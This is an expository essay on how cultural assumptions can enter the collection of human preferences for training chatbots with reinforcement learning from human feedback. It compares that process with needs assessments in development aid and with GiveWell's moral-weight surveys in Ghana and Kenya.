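# Cultural bias in asking non-Western people about their values for AI training

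## How human values are collected for AI training

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgments of what counts as a good answer. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage it continues whatever text it is given, which may not answer the user's question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), gives the example of a raw model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced the name George W. Bush, then went on about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers show people several answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This technique is called reinforcement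 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Collecting human values for AI training is one form of elicitation, which means any procedure for getting people to state or reveal what they value, whether by survey, choice, rating or discussion. The designers of the procedure write the questions, decide which answers to allow, tell respondents how to judge, and pick a rule for adding up the results. When the designers mostly come from one cultural setting, their procedure may misrepresent people who settle moral questions in another way, for instance by asking what they owe to relatives and neighbours. Development agencies ran into this problem before AI companies did.

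### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose someone types into a chatbot: "My cousin has asked me to help with his daughter's school fees. I was going to put the money into savings. What should I do?" To train on this text, called a prompt, a developer has the model generate candidate answers, in this case two. Answer A advises the user to build an emergency fund first, says that adults are responsible for their own finances, and offers a polite way to decline. Answer B suggests sending half and saving half. These two answers are the candidate set, from which a rater (a person whose judgments become training or evaluation data) must choose. The rater reads the developer's instructions and both answers, then picks one, and the record of that choice is called a preference comparison.

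*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic first-hand account of the whole procedure. It describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, turned a raw model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT. Raters first wrote example answers by hand, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked between four and nine generated answers to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. OpenAI used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.

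In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step and no human labels, because the reward model replaces the raters. If it learned from the comparisons that declining politely is better than sending half, it will also reward that kind of advice for prompts about uncles, neighbours and funerals that no rater saw.

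The basic process used in 2022 survives, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers now repeat it many times, updating the comparisons, instructions and reward models as they go. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of training among several, alongside training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He also reports that AI models now supply many of the judgments that only people could once give. This saves money, but an AI judge may pass on its own biases. Questions like the one about the cousin's school fees have no checkable answer, so somebody's preferences, or a machine's imitation of them, still determine what the model learns about them.

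### From choices to scores

The standard way to fit a reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Give every answer a hidden strength p, some positive number, and suppose that a judge picks A over B with probability pA/(pA + pB). Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), so that scores can take any value, negative ones included. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives

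P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. To fit the model, the developer calculates the probability that the current scores gave to each answer a rater chose, and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer was one point ahead and 1.31 if it was one point behind. Training reduces the average penalty across the recorded choices.

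The formula assumes that all raters share one scale of value. Each answer has the same score whoever is judging, because no term in the formula represents the rater. When a rater picks the lower-scoring answer, the formula treats that choice as noise. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well, and it surely is for many tasks. Most people comparing a clear summary with a garbled one, for example, judge by the same scale.

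The formula used to predict which answer a rater will prefer may misrepresent people who consider some obligations absolute. It gives every answer a finite score, so the predicted probability never quite reaches zero or one, and a large enough advantage elsewhere can always make up for a fault. Someone may believe that a decent person never refuses to pay a child's school fees, however much interest the money would earn in savings, but the formula can record this only as a large difference between scores. Often even the size of the difference is lost. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that they commonly keep only which answer was preferred for training.

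### Five places where a cultural assumption can enter

Ouyang and colleagues hired about forty contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. They checked whether the results depended on these particular people. Reward models trained on some of the raters predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on, and a separate group of raters who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. These results are decent evidence that the model was not fitted to the quirks of a few individuals, but they show little about culture, because the separate group came from the same two suppliers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue that the make-up of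 the group matters because social position shapes what people notice as well as what they approve of. They think no single rater needs to be balanced, because balance can come from the contrast between people who hold definite and different views. Their argument is based on the philosophy of science, and they did not test it experimentally.

The questions themselves can also carry assumptions. OpenAI drew most of its prompts from customers who were trying out its models. For most of the project, it admitted those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. Over 96% of the data was in English. The wording of a question matters as much as its origin. The cousin prompt presents sending money and saving it as opposites, but they may not be for a person with no insurance and no bank. Helping a cousin this year may be her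 best available way of making sure that someone helps her next year.

The answers offered also limit what a rater can express. A rater whose family handles such matters through an aunt who remembers who has helped whom might think the right advice is to speak to the aunt, or to ask three other relatives to share the fees. Neither answer A nor answer B contains that advice, so the rater picks the less bad of the two, and the record looks the same as if the rater had found that answer excellent. Lambert states that a comparison expresses quality only relative to the alternatives shown, and that a reward model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

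Ouyang and colleagues wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They conclude that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'. During training they told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater following the training rule might well mark down an answer that dwells on the cousin's daughter, since she is not the user.

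A rule that everyone accepts can still mean different things to different people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may understand as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something the user can act on. If raters differ in this way, the question lacks measurement invariance, which means it does not measure the same thing in the same way in every group compared. Checking whether raters repeat their own answers will not reveal the problem, because each rater can apply their own meaning consistently. To find it, researchers have to ask raters what they took the word to mean, or test statistically whether an item behaves differently across groups.

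The last step, pooling, combines many people's judgments into one score or one winning answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how standard pipelines reduce differing judgments to a single number, and measures the loss among Malaysian participants. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons, so there was often nothing to pool. Where several people judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time, which means there was a good deal of disagreement that went unrecorded for most prompts.

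None of this shows that a particular disagreement is cultural. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people asked for an opinion will often produce one on the spot, and that caution applies to every case of this kind. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that the same person, asked the same political question months apart, may give answers that look almost random. In two sets of AI feedback data, Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that was systematic rather than random. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A gap between Nairobi and Boston on the cousin question might reflect two moralities, but it might also reflect two readings of the instructions, the price of school, or people in both cities who had no view until somebody asked.

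### WEIRD samples and moralities of obligation

Psychologists have also had to consider whom they study. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the term WEIRD for societies that are Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic. They pointed out that researchers had drawn most of their participants from these societies and then written about human beings in general.

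According to *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), most of the people who label data for AI companies already live in poorer countries outside the WEIRD world. They apply categories from WEIRD countries, set by instructions and task designs that they seldom have any chance to question, and the finished models then serve customers in WEIRD countries. Smart and colleagues base this account on other people's fieldwork and on social theory, and they concede that reliable figures are scarce because companies keep them private. If they are right, a company can have an entirely non-WEIRD workforce and still collect WEIRD judgments, so recruiting more widely may change who is asked without changing the rest of the procedure.

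Such a procedure might miss moral thinking that starts from relationships. Moral thinking that starts from the individual asks what she needs, what she is entitled to and what others may not do to her, and it treats many of her ties to other people as hers to form or end. On that view, the money is the user's, and giving it to the cousin would be admirable but optional. Moral thinking can also start from a person's place among others, as a daughter, a cousin or a neighbour, and ask what that place requires. The cousin's request may then have the force of a debt, and refusing it may harm a relationship in which other people also have a stake. On one reading of Confucian thought, norms of conduct are worth keeping for their own sake and shape what individuals come to want, so a method that begins by collecting individual wants starts in the wrong place. Ubuntu, an ethic from southern Africa,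 also starts from relationships, though with different commitments.

Both ways of thinking occur in every country. A man in Ohio may sell his truck to pay for his nephew's lawyer because he sees it as an uncle's duty, and a young woman in Lagos may insist that her wages are hers. Most people probably use both, depending on the situation. "Non-Western" is therefore only a coarse label for people outside Western Europe, North America and Australasia. It covers traditions that disagree with one another about hierarchy, religion and how far family duty extends at least as sharply as any of them disagrees with a Western one. Two raters may both want the cousin to get his money, one because he believes God commands charity and the other because the grandfather has already promised it, and then disagree on the next prompt.

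### Why development aid belongs here

Aid agencies also turn distant people's answers into numbers that others act on. A charity's head office may have to choose between malaria nets and cash grants for villages that most of its staff will never visit. It sends interviewers from house to house with a questionnaire, and an analyst combines the replies to guide how the budget is spent. Cultural bias can enter at the same five points: which households are asked, which questions they get, which replies are allowed, whose idea of a good life is used, and how the replies are averaged.

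Aid surveys are an imperfect comparison for AI rating. A villager who answers an aid survey describes her own life and may feel the consequences, whereas an AI rater is usually paid to follow instructions and judge answers on behalf of users she will never meet. Aid workers can also go back and ask whether a new well was useful. But aid has a longer record, and its planners had to decide what to ask poor people decades before anyone trained a reward model on ratings of chatbot answers. They often settled the list of human needs before the interviews began.

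## Lists of universal needs in development aid

In the 1970s the World Bank led an attempt to organise aid around what poor people need. Planners set target amounts of food, water, clothing, shelter, health care and education, then looked for ways to provide them. They worked from a needs list, a fixed set of things every person supposedly needs, which planners use to assess how people are doing. *Needs*, a handbook entry on ethics and economics, describes how critics came to see the approach as materialistic, too general and top-down. Some supporters of basic needs wanted a different approach. *Basic Human Needs*, a paper that contrasts the idea with maximising growth, concludes that the needs that matter are those workers and peasants perceive themselves.

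The approach lost much of its support in the 1980s. In their 1991 book A Theory of Human Need, Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to derive a list of needs that would hold in every culture and still leave people free to meet them in their own way.

### From serious harm to eleven needs

Gough's *Lists and thresholds* begins its argument by distinguishing needs from wants. A want comes from a person's own preferences and surroundings, while a need is a goal that everyone has reason to pursue because failing to meet it will cause them serious harm. Doyal and Gough define serious harm as a fundamental inability to pursue one's own vision of a good life. Sadness and anxiety do not count in themselves. A monk and a cattle trader want different lives, but tuberculosis can stop either of them from living as he wants. Since people pursue any such life among other people, Doyal and Gough also describe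 serious harm as an obstacle to taking part in society.

Doyal and Gough then argue, following Immanuel Kant, that to act at all a person needs a working body and a mind able to deliberate and choose. They therefore identify two basic needs, physical health and autonomy. Autonomy means the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. A person's degree of autonomy depends on her mental health, how well she understands her culture and what it expects of her, and her opportunities to do things that her society considers significant. Doyal and Gough add a more demanding level, critical autonomy, which is the capacity to compare cultural rules, question those of one's own culture and work with others to change them. Critical autonomy also requires political freedom.

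Health and autonomy are too abstract to guide a budget, so Doyal and Gough connect them with actual goods. They borrow the word "satisfier" from the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef for any object, activity or relationship that meets a need. Satisfiers differ from place to place. People eat rice in one village and millet porridge in another, but both foods provide the calories that people everywhere need to stay healthy. Doyal and Gough look for characteristics like this that support health or autonomy in every culture, and call them intermediate needs. Six groups mainly serve health: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, a safe physical environment, safe birth control and childbearing, and appropriate health care. Another five mainly serve autonomy: a secure childhood, significant close relationships, physical security, economic security and appropriate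 education.

The rule for inclusion is strict enough to exclude sexual relationships, which most people value, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without sex. The evidence for each item comes from the natural and social sciences, including anthropologists' comparisons of cultures. Doyal and Gough also want ordinary people's experience to correct the experts, for example through focus groups, but Gough admits that they had not yet worked out exactly how to reconcile the two kinds of knowledge.

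For each intermediate need, they also look for the smallest amount that allows the best level of health and autonomy, assuming that extra amounts do less and less good and eventually none. They estimate that best level from the record of the most successful country. In the late 1980s they chose Sweden, with Costa Rica as the standard for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones. Each need counts separately, so more schooling cannot make up for dirty water.

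### How two Ethiopian communities rated their own goals

Gough criticises the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum for never systematically testing her list of ten central human capabilities against the values and experiences of poor people. His own list was open to the same complaint. The Research Group on Wellbeing in Developing Countries at the University of Bath, in which he took part, tried to address this with fieldwork at twenty-four sites in four countries. One of the group's studies compared the 1991 list with the goals of people in two remote, food-insecure farming communities in Ethiopia. Dessu, in the Amhara region, is about 60% Muslim and 40% Christian, and Kedada, in Oromia, is almost entirely Muslim.

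About sixty people in each place completed a questionnaire in Amharic or Oromo. It contained about 45 goals, and respondents rated how necessary each one was for them to be happy. "Not necessary" scored 0, "necessary" 1 and "very necessary" 2. The needs list and the villagers' goals matched best on health, which 118 of 123 people rated "very necessary". The average scores for some other goals were more mixed:

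| Goal | Dessu | Kedada | Matching item among the eleven needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily food | 1.8 | 1.7 | Nutritious food and clean water |
| A place to live | 1.5 | 1.8 | Protective housing |
| Education for oneself | 1.1 | 1.5 | Appropriate education |
| Education for one's children | 1.1 | 1.9 | Appropriate education |
| Being of good character | 1.7 | 1.9 | None |
| Communication with God | 1.7 | 1.8 | None |
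| Peace of mind | 1.7 | 1.8 | None |

Daily food ranked sixth in Dessu and twenty-fourth in Kedada, while being of good character ranked tenth in Dessu and fourth in Kedada. This suggests that very poor people think about more than survival. But the ranks exaggerate the differences. In Kedada, good character scored 0.2 points higher than food, a gap that about a dozen people could produce by choosing "very necessary" instead of "necessary".

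Respondents disagreed more about education. Fourteen in Dessu called their own education unnecessary, and ten said the same about their children's, but only one person there denied that knowledge was important. Respondents probably took "education" to mean government schools, and many also valued religious teaching or the skills children learn by working beside their parents. People also disagreed about close relationships. Eighteen people across the two sites, eleven of them women, called marriage unnecessary. Women in Kedada rated having children 0.7 on average, although people there stigmatise women who cannot have any.

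Peace in the community and improvement of the community ranked high in Kedada, but seven of the top ten goals in Dessu were material, and people in both places rated friends and family below land, irrigation and livestock. These results only partly support the expectation that communal villagers would correct the individualism of Western experts. People may have stressed what they lacked. A farmer on good terms with his neighbours may worry more about water for his fields, and a mother of five may see no need for a sixth child. A low rating can therefore mean either that a goal matters little to someone or that she has already reached it.

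The study cannot refute Doyal and Gough's theory, and the researchers did not claim it could. Respondents rated what they required to be happy, whereas the theory defines needs by serious harm and sets happiness aside. Nobody checked afterwards how people had understood the question. The questionnaire had no items closely matching clean water, safe childbirth or physical security, and it did not ask directly about autonomy. People were also rating a list of goals that researchers had prepared. The answers still give good reason to doubt that everyone wants what the experts say everyone needs, especially schooling. They also include goals that were very important to most respondents but have no obvious place among the eleven needs.

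### The people who choose the categories

Robert Chambers, a British scholar known for research methods in which poor people do much of the analysis, argues in *Ideas for development* (2004) that powerful people in central places usually choose the words in which everyone else has to discuss poverty. He points to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, to the dominance of English, and to engineers and economists who prefer things they can count. Professionals have often defined poverty by income or consumption alone because a single measure was convenient. That definition leaves out powerlessness, humiliation and physical weakness. He wants poor people to list and analyse their circumstances in their own words.

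The Dessu answers illustrate Chambers's point. An agency whose form listed only "education" would have reported that fourteen people saw no value in learning. Because the actual form also listed "knowledge", the researchers could see that most of those people were probably rejecting only one kind of learning. Chambers presents his argument as tentative, personal and drawn from practice. It does not tell an agency how to proceed when villagers' categories conflict with one another.

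An obvious remedy is to ask more people, and Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, said he had done so. In *Cultural Violence*, he divides basic needs into survival, well-being, identity or meaning, and freedom, and says this division came out of extensive dialogues in many parts of the world. He also admitted that his list carried Western biases. Such dialogues can leave biases in place because whoever conducts them still has to choose a few headings and sort many remarks under them. Theorists can choose different headings, and Galtung has one for meaning, under which communication with God would fit easily, while Doyal and Gough have none.

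William Easterly, an economist at New York University, objects instead to official estimates of how much money poor countries need. The subtitle of his paper *How to assess the needs for aid?* gives the answer "Don't ask" (Easterly, 2005). In the abstract, in NYU DRI's *Our Research*, he contends that such estimates make sense only to people who think like central planners and expect a large bureaucracy to dictate quantities of each good and service. He connects this thinking with the theory, which he considers discredited, that poor countries are stuck in a trap from which only a large inflow of aid can free them.

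Easterly's objection would apply even to a needs list with no cultural bias, because a ministry with a correct list may still be unable to deliver what is on it. He does not reject all aid, and in a later article he credits more modest, "marginal" efforts with some successes in Africa, such as a dramatic fall in mortality. Those successes concern health, the goal on which nearly everyone in Dessu and Kedada agreed with the experts. His argument is therefore a better reason to distrust grand plans built on a needs list than to abandon such lists.

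Some of the distortion in needs assessments has little to do with culture. In 2003 the Overseas Development Institute, a British research centre, published *According to need?*, a year-long study by Darcy and Hofmann of how agencies assess needs in emergencies, with case studies that included southern Sudan, Somalia and southern Africa. It found that aid workers used "need" in at least three senses and often confused them: a basic human requirement, the lack of it, and a particular kind of help. For example, an agency that distributes grain may record that an undernourished family needs grain, although cash or a job might serve the family better.

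Agencies had a motive for this mistake. Darcy and Hofmann report that agencies typically carried out assessments to support their funding proposals, and tended to look at each situation in terms of their own programmes. Their interviewees believed that formal assessments often had only a marginal effect on decisions. A Somali organisation with grain to distribute would have the same reason as a Swiss one to report a need for grain. Checking what the assessor had to offer and who was paying would help show whether Western assumptions were to blame for a bad assessment.

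### The case for a common minimum

Des Gasper, a development ethicist, takes the charge of European bias seriously but thinks that many critics draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Culture and Development Ethics*, Gasper (1996) asks how one can avoid assuming that European culture is valid everywhere without placing every culture beyond criticism. He compares women's lives in Pakistan and Tanzania in the 1980s. Average real income was four times as high in Pakistan, but maternal mortality was 50% higher. Pakistani women were only half as likely as Pakistani men to be able to read, while Tanzanian women had almost caught up with men. Gasper asks, with some sarcasm, whether certain people simply prefer short lives without literacy, and then whether the difference would be acceptable even if the women of both countries were equally content.

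Gasper also finds an inconsistency in writers who claim that ways of life are too different to compare. The Development Dictionary, a 1992 collection of attacks on the idea of development, makes this claim but also criticises American values, which is itself a comparison. He adds that if each group could judge itself only by its own norms, the strong could use their difference as an excuse for exploiting the weak, as he says happened in apartheid South Africa. He thinks a theory of basic needs can supply a common minimum, with details that vary by culture, but warns that a longer list may inspire some people and lose the agreement of others.

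Gough answers relativists with an example from medicine. Severely depressed people in widely different cultures feel hopeless and lack energy, and this disables them in similar ways, even where local explanations of the illness contradict one another. A healer who blames a spirit and a psychiatrist who blames a mood disorder can agree that a woman has stopped eating and no longer looks after her fields. This is a strong argument for counting health as a universal need, but a weaker one for autonomy, because cultures disagree about how much a person should decide for herself, not just about what prevents her from doing so.

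Doyal and Gough also argue from duty. Every social group gives its members duties, and it makes no sense to assign someone a duty she cannot perform, so the group owes her whatever she needs to perform it. A family that expects a daughter-in-law to carry water and raise children cannot consistently deny her food or medical care. Someone could accept this argument without believing that individuals and their choices come first. However, it entitles the daughter-in-law only to what her duties require. If the family expects her to obey and never to read, the argument gives her little claim to schooling, and Doyal and Gough need their separate case for autonomy to establish one.

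Outsiders can also do serious harm when they lower a standard to fit a place. Darcy and Hofmann found that people in the aid system tended to accept high rates of acute malnutrition as normal in places like southern Sudan, and so did not demand the response they might have expected elsewhere. This was a failure of aid organisations and is not evidence that Sudanese parents thought hunger acceptable. A universal threshold would at least have required someone to explain why the same degree of hunger mattered less there.

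### Women's schooling and the problem of adapted wishes

The figures from Kedada show why an agency cannot solve the problem just by asking people what they want. Men there rated their own education at 1.8 on average, and women rated theirs at 1.2. Suppose an agency is considering an evening literacy class for women. If it interviews heads of household, who are usually men, it will find strong demand for education, but mostly from men who want it for themselves. If it averages everyone's answers, it will get about 1.5, which describes neither group well. If it asks only the women, it may decide that they care more about other things and instead fund a bridge, which Kedada residents rated at 1.9.

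A supporter of the needs list would object that the women's answers may reflect adaptive preferences, meaning that people come to want only what they can get. A woman whose parents never sent her to school, and who spends her days cooking and fetching water and firewood, may have stopped thinking of reading as something for her. The Bath group's researchers suspected something like this. Gough reports Nussbaum's view that people's judgments are more reliable when they enjoy equal respect, know something of the world, and are free from intimidation and desperate want. In a later paper on climate change, Gough gives adaptive preferences as one of several reasons for measuring wellbeing by needs rather than by how far people get what they want.

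But the women may also have judged their situation correctly. If no job within reach requires reading, and the class meets when they have to cook, a low rating is sensible. One mother in Dessu said that her children needed education but she did not. She might have lowered her hopes only for her own life, or she might have noticed that opportunities for educated young people were growing, too late for her. The agency cannot tell which from a single rating. It could learn more by asking whether she would attend if somebody else fetched the water, or by running a small class and seeing whether the women who joined wanted to give it up. Nussbaum predicts that they would not, because people who have gained a new capability rarely want to lose it. The class would be an imperfect test, since the keenest women would probably join first.

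Analysts can also use the idea of adaptive preferences to ignore people. The political theorist Steven Lukes has warned that claims to know others' real interests can license tyranny. If an analyst explains away every answer that disagrees with the list, no answer can count against it. She should at least show, with evidence other than the answer itself, that the respondent's options were narrow. She should examine answers that agree with the list just as closely. A woman who praises schools to a visitor from an organisation known for building them may also be adapting to what she can get.

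Watching what people do instead of asking them also leads to errors. In the Dessu mother's household, the father had learned to read through a literacy programme and found work that made the family one of the richest in the community. He said he hoped to educate all his children. Yet he kept his eldest son and eldest daughter at home when the farm was short of labour, and sent younger ones to school when the shortage eased. An observer in the bad years might have concluded that he did not care about education. His eldest son, who at fourteen was farming full time and had never been to school, rated education "very necessary". An agency that recorded only one answer for this household would have had to choose which one.

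The same difficulty arises when somebody claims to speak for a whole community. A researcher in the Bath group heard a story in Peru about an Andean village that had received compensation for the effects of mining. The mayor wanted to spend it on clean water, a school or a paved road. Residents preferred instruments for a festival band, and he called them ignorant. They later threw him out and got their band. It is unclear from the story whether parents of sick infants were among those who wanted the instruments, or whether they felt able to disagree. Gasper makes the general point that the moral weight of a consensus depends on the conditions that produced it.

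National governments claim to speak for communities too. Chambers recalls that drafts of a World Bank report on participation used the term "primary stakeholders" to give priority to poor people a project might help or harm. The Bank reportedly dropped the term from the final version after some of its directors from countries of the South objected to interference in internal politics. Both the objectors and most of the people the term would have favoured were non-Western, so the Bank could not have decided between them by deferring to non-Western voices.

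### How far satisfiers answer the critics

The distinction between needs and satisfiers works well in several of these cases. It explains how people in Dessu could dismiss schooling but prize knowledge, since they shared the need but doubted the local satisfier. It also identifies the error of an agency that writes "grain" instead of "nourishment". Marriage is a harder test, because the list includes significant close relationships and many respondents called marriage unnecessary. But some marriages in rural Ethiopia involve abduction or rape. *Needs* explains that Max-Neef called a supposed satisfier a "violator" if it completely fails to meet the need, even though people may get used to it, so a woman can reject a violent marriage because she needs close relationships.

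Religion fits less well, because under Doyal and Gough's rule communication with God cannot be a universal need if some people live healthy and autonomous lives without it. They could still call prayer a satisfier, since it may give a person confidence or bring her into the company of others. A believer in Kedada might reply that they have the order backwards, and that she wants health so that she can serve God. The theory allows her to live that way, but an assessor using it would record her prayers only for their effect on her health and autonomy. In a separate critique, Gasper called the theory's omission of parts of life such as sex and religion "parsimony". He also accused Doyal and Gough of "over-reach", since they begin with the avoidance of serious harm and end by defending critical autonomy and the best possible satisfaction of needs. Gough calls the criticism "well taken", though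 he defends the distinction between the two levels of autonomy.

The Andean band raises the opposite worry. Playing at festivals is a way of taking part in society, so a defender of the theory could count the instruments as a satisfier and say the villagers had been meeting a universal need all along. That may be right, but if an analyst can fit any choice into the list afterward, the fit is no evidence for the list. The distinction between needs and satisfiers helps most when people use it beforehand to ask which local arrangements would meet a need. Answering that takes local knowledge, so Chambers's question about whose words count applies to satisfiers too.

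Agencies can answer charges of paternalism more easily if they offer adults options without insisting that they use them. Gough concedes that his theory gives too little weight to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between what people do and what they are able to do. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but the person fasting could eat. On this view, the agency in Kedada could offer the literacy class when women are free and accept that some will stay away. It would still have overruled their low rating by deciding to spend money on the class.

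Spending decisions are also where the list helps least. Doyal and Gough hold that one need cannot compensate for another. That may be true of the people who have the needs, but an agency that can afford either a well or a clinic must still choose. Their thresholds can show how far a village falls short on water and on health care, but someone has to supply weights to compare the two shortfalls. The American charity evaluator GiveWell has tried to obtain such weights by asking people in Ghana and Kenya.

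## Lives against cash: surveys in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell tells donors which charities do the most good per dollar. Some of the charities it recommends prevent deaths from malaria and others give money to very poor families, so it compares them on a common scale, using numbers it calls moral weights. For several years it asked its own staff for these numbers and used the median. By August 2019 the staff weights implied that preventing the death of a child under five did as much good as doubling 48 people's consumption for a year. In *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), GiveWell explains that it had found very little research that asked people in low-income countries how they would make such trade-offs.

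GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research organisation that works in Africa and Asia, to survey people much like those its charities serve. After pilots in one Kenyan county in 2018, IDinsight's interviewers visited poor households in two regions of Ghana and two of Kenya between May and September 2019. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods to Benefit–Cost* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the main account of the results. It covers 1,820 adults, fewer than half of whom could both read and write. Interviewers asked people what they would pay to reduce their own risk of death, and whether they would choose saving children or handing out cash for their community.

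### Paying for a smaller risk of death

Economists often express what people would pay for safety as the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 1,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 1,000. Together they would pay $100,000 to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $100,000. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price at which anyone would agree to die.

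The interviewers began by explaining chance with lotteries, dangerous roads and grids of coloured figures. They asked each person to imagine a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. Respondents could pay in small instalments over the ten years, because people in the pilots tended to name whatever cash they had to hand. The interviewers repeated the question for a medicine that would cut the risk to 10 in 1,000, and also asked parents about medicine for one of their children.

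On average, people who passed comprehension checks would pay $393 for the weaker medicine, in dollars adjusted for local prices. That is about half of what the average person in the sample consumed in a year. Dividing $393 by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives a value of about $78,600. The implied value was $90,500 among people who heard about the weaker medicine first and $66,800 among those who heard about the stronger one first. The figures differ because people offered only about 50% more for twice the protection. In one pilot, a thirtyfold increase in the medicine's effect roughly doubled what people would pay. Respondents in rich countries make similar errors, so the method has this weakness wherever researchers use it.

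Even so, asking people directly produced information that extrapolation would have missed. Analysts usually estimate the value of a life by taking an American figure and scaling it down by income. Their preferred formula predicts about $14,000 for people as poor as those surveyed, though two alternatives predict $76,000 and $121,000.

### Choosing for the community

In the second exercise, respondents took the role of someone choosing programmes for their community. In GiveWell's example, one programme saves six young children and gives $1,000 each to five families, while the other saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten families. Choosing the second means giving up one child's life for five more transfers. Respondents don't have to spend their own money or understand small probabilities, and they can take fairness into account.

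The interviewers first asked each person to list what a family might do with the money. They then presented three choices, with between 15 and 105 families receiving transfers. If the respondent chose the same side each time, the interviewers raised the number of transfers to 1,000 and then to 10,000, at which point the choice was between saving one more child and giving out $10 million in cash. Someone who would rather save the child than fund 45 more transfers, but would rather fund 65 more transfers than save the child, values the child's life at between $45,000 and $65,000.

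About 54% of respondents switched to cash at some point, around half of them at $30,000 per life or less. Another 8% always chose the cash. The remaining 37.8% (685 people) chose the extra child every time, even over 10,000 cash transfers. Researchers call such people never-switchers because they keep the same choice however much the alternative improves. They made up 23.8% of respondents in Kenya and 52.1% in Ghana.

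### Why one exchange rate does not fit

To turn these choices into a value, Redfern and colleagues gave each programme a score:

score = a × (children saved) + b × (transfers given)

The gap between two programmes' scores then predicts how likely a respondent is to choose one over the other, using the same S-shaped formula that AI developers use to fit reward models. Dividing a by b gives the number of transfers worth one child's life. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.01, a life is worth 90 transfers, and respondents should split evenly when the programme that saves one child fewer offers 90 more transfers. The model assumes everyone shares the same a and b. Redfern and colleagues call this unrealistic, but they had too few answers from each person to estimate separate values. The model also assumes the ten-thousandth transfer is worth as much as the first.

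A person who puts life absolutely first has no such exchange rate, because no amount of cash makes up for a child's life. Economists call her preferences lexical, by analogy with a dictionary, which sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. She may still care a good deal about cash, and would choose the programme with more transfers if both saved the same number of children. The formula can predict that she will refuse every possible offer only if b is zero, but that would wrongly imply that she does not care about cash at all, and would leave a/b undefined.

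When many respondents refuse every offer they see, the estimate of b falls towards zero and the ratio of a to b becomes extremely unstable. If a is 1, a life is worth 200 transfers when b is 0.005, 1,000 when b is 0.001, and minus 1,000 when b is −0.001. The estimate for Ghana was 200.9 transfers with a standard error of 1,352, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2,450 to 2,850. The estimate for Kenya, 14.5 with a standard error of 67, is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The combined estimate of 91.1, with a standard error of 44, is more precise but far from both national estimates.

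The researchers fitted the model only to each person's first three choices, because they had made the extreme offers only to people who had not yet switched. The model therefore cannot distinguish someone who would have accepted 1,000 transfers from someone who turned down 10,000.

An average that leaves out the never-switchers describes only the people who accepted the trade. The median works better because it depends only on the order of the answers, so a refusal can be treated as a very high value. Across both countries, the median respondent valued a child's life at more than $30,000. In Ghana, however, the median respondent is a never-switcher, so there is no figure to report. It would be more accurate to report that about half the respondents in Ghana accepted no price they were offered, and then describe the other half.

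A similar problem produced a stranger result when interviewers asked about age. Respondents chose between programmes that would save different numbers of people in different age groups, such as 300 children under five or 500 adults aged 19 to 40. With the value of a child under five set at 1, the model's estimates were 0.79 for someone aged 5 to 18, 0.11 for someone aged 19 to 40, and −0.71 for someone over 40 (−1.52 in Ghana). Taken literally, the negative values mean that saving someone over 40 makes a programme worse.

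Many respondents always saved the younger group, whatever the numbers. Someone who follows that rule would save 100 small children rather than 500 people over 40. A formula that adds up the value of the lives saved can fit such choices more closely by giving each older life a negative value. In interviews, respondents gave many reasons for saving the young, but none argued that older people's lives were harmful. Redfern and colleagues sensibly decline to take the negative value literally. When the same respondents said what they would pay to protect themselves, the answers of those over 40 implied a value of $71,700, not far below the $83,700 for younger adults.

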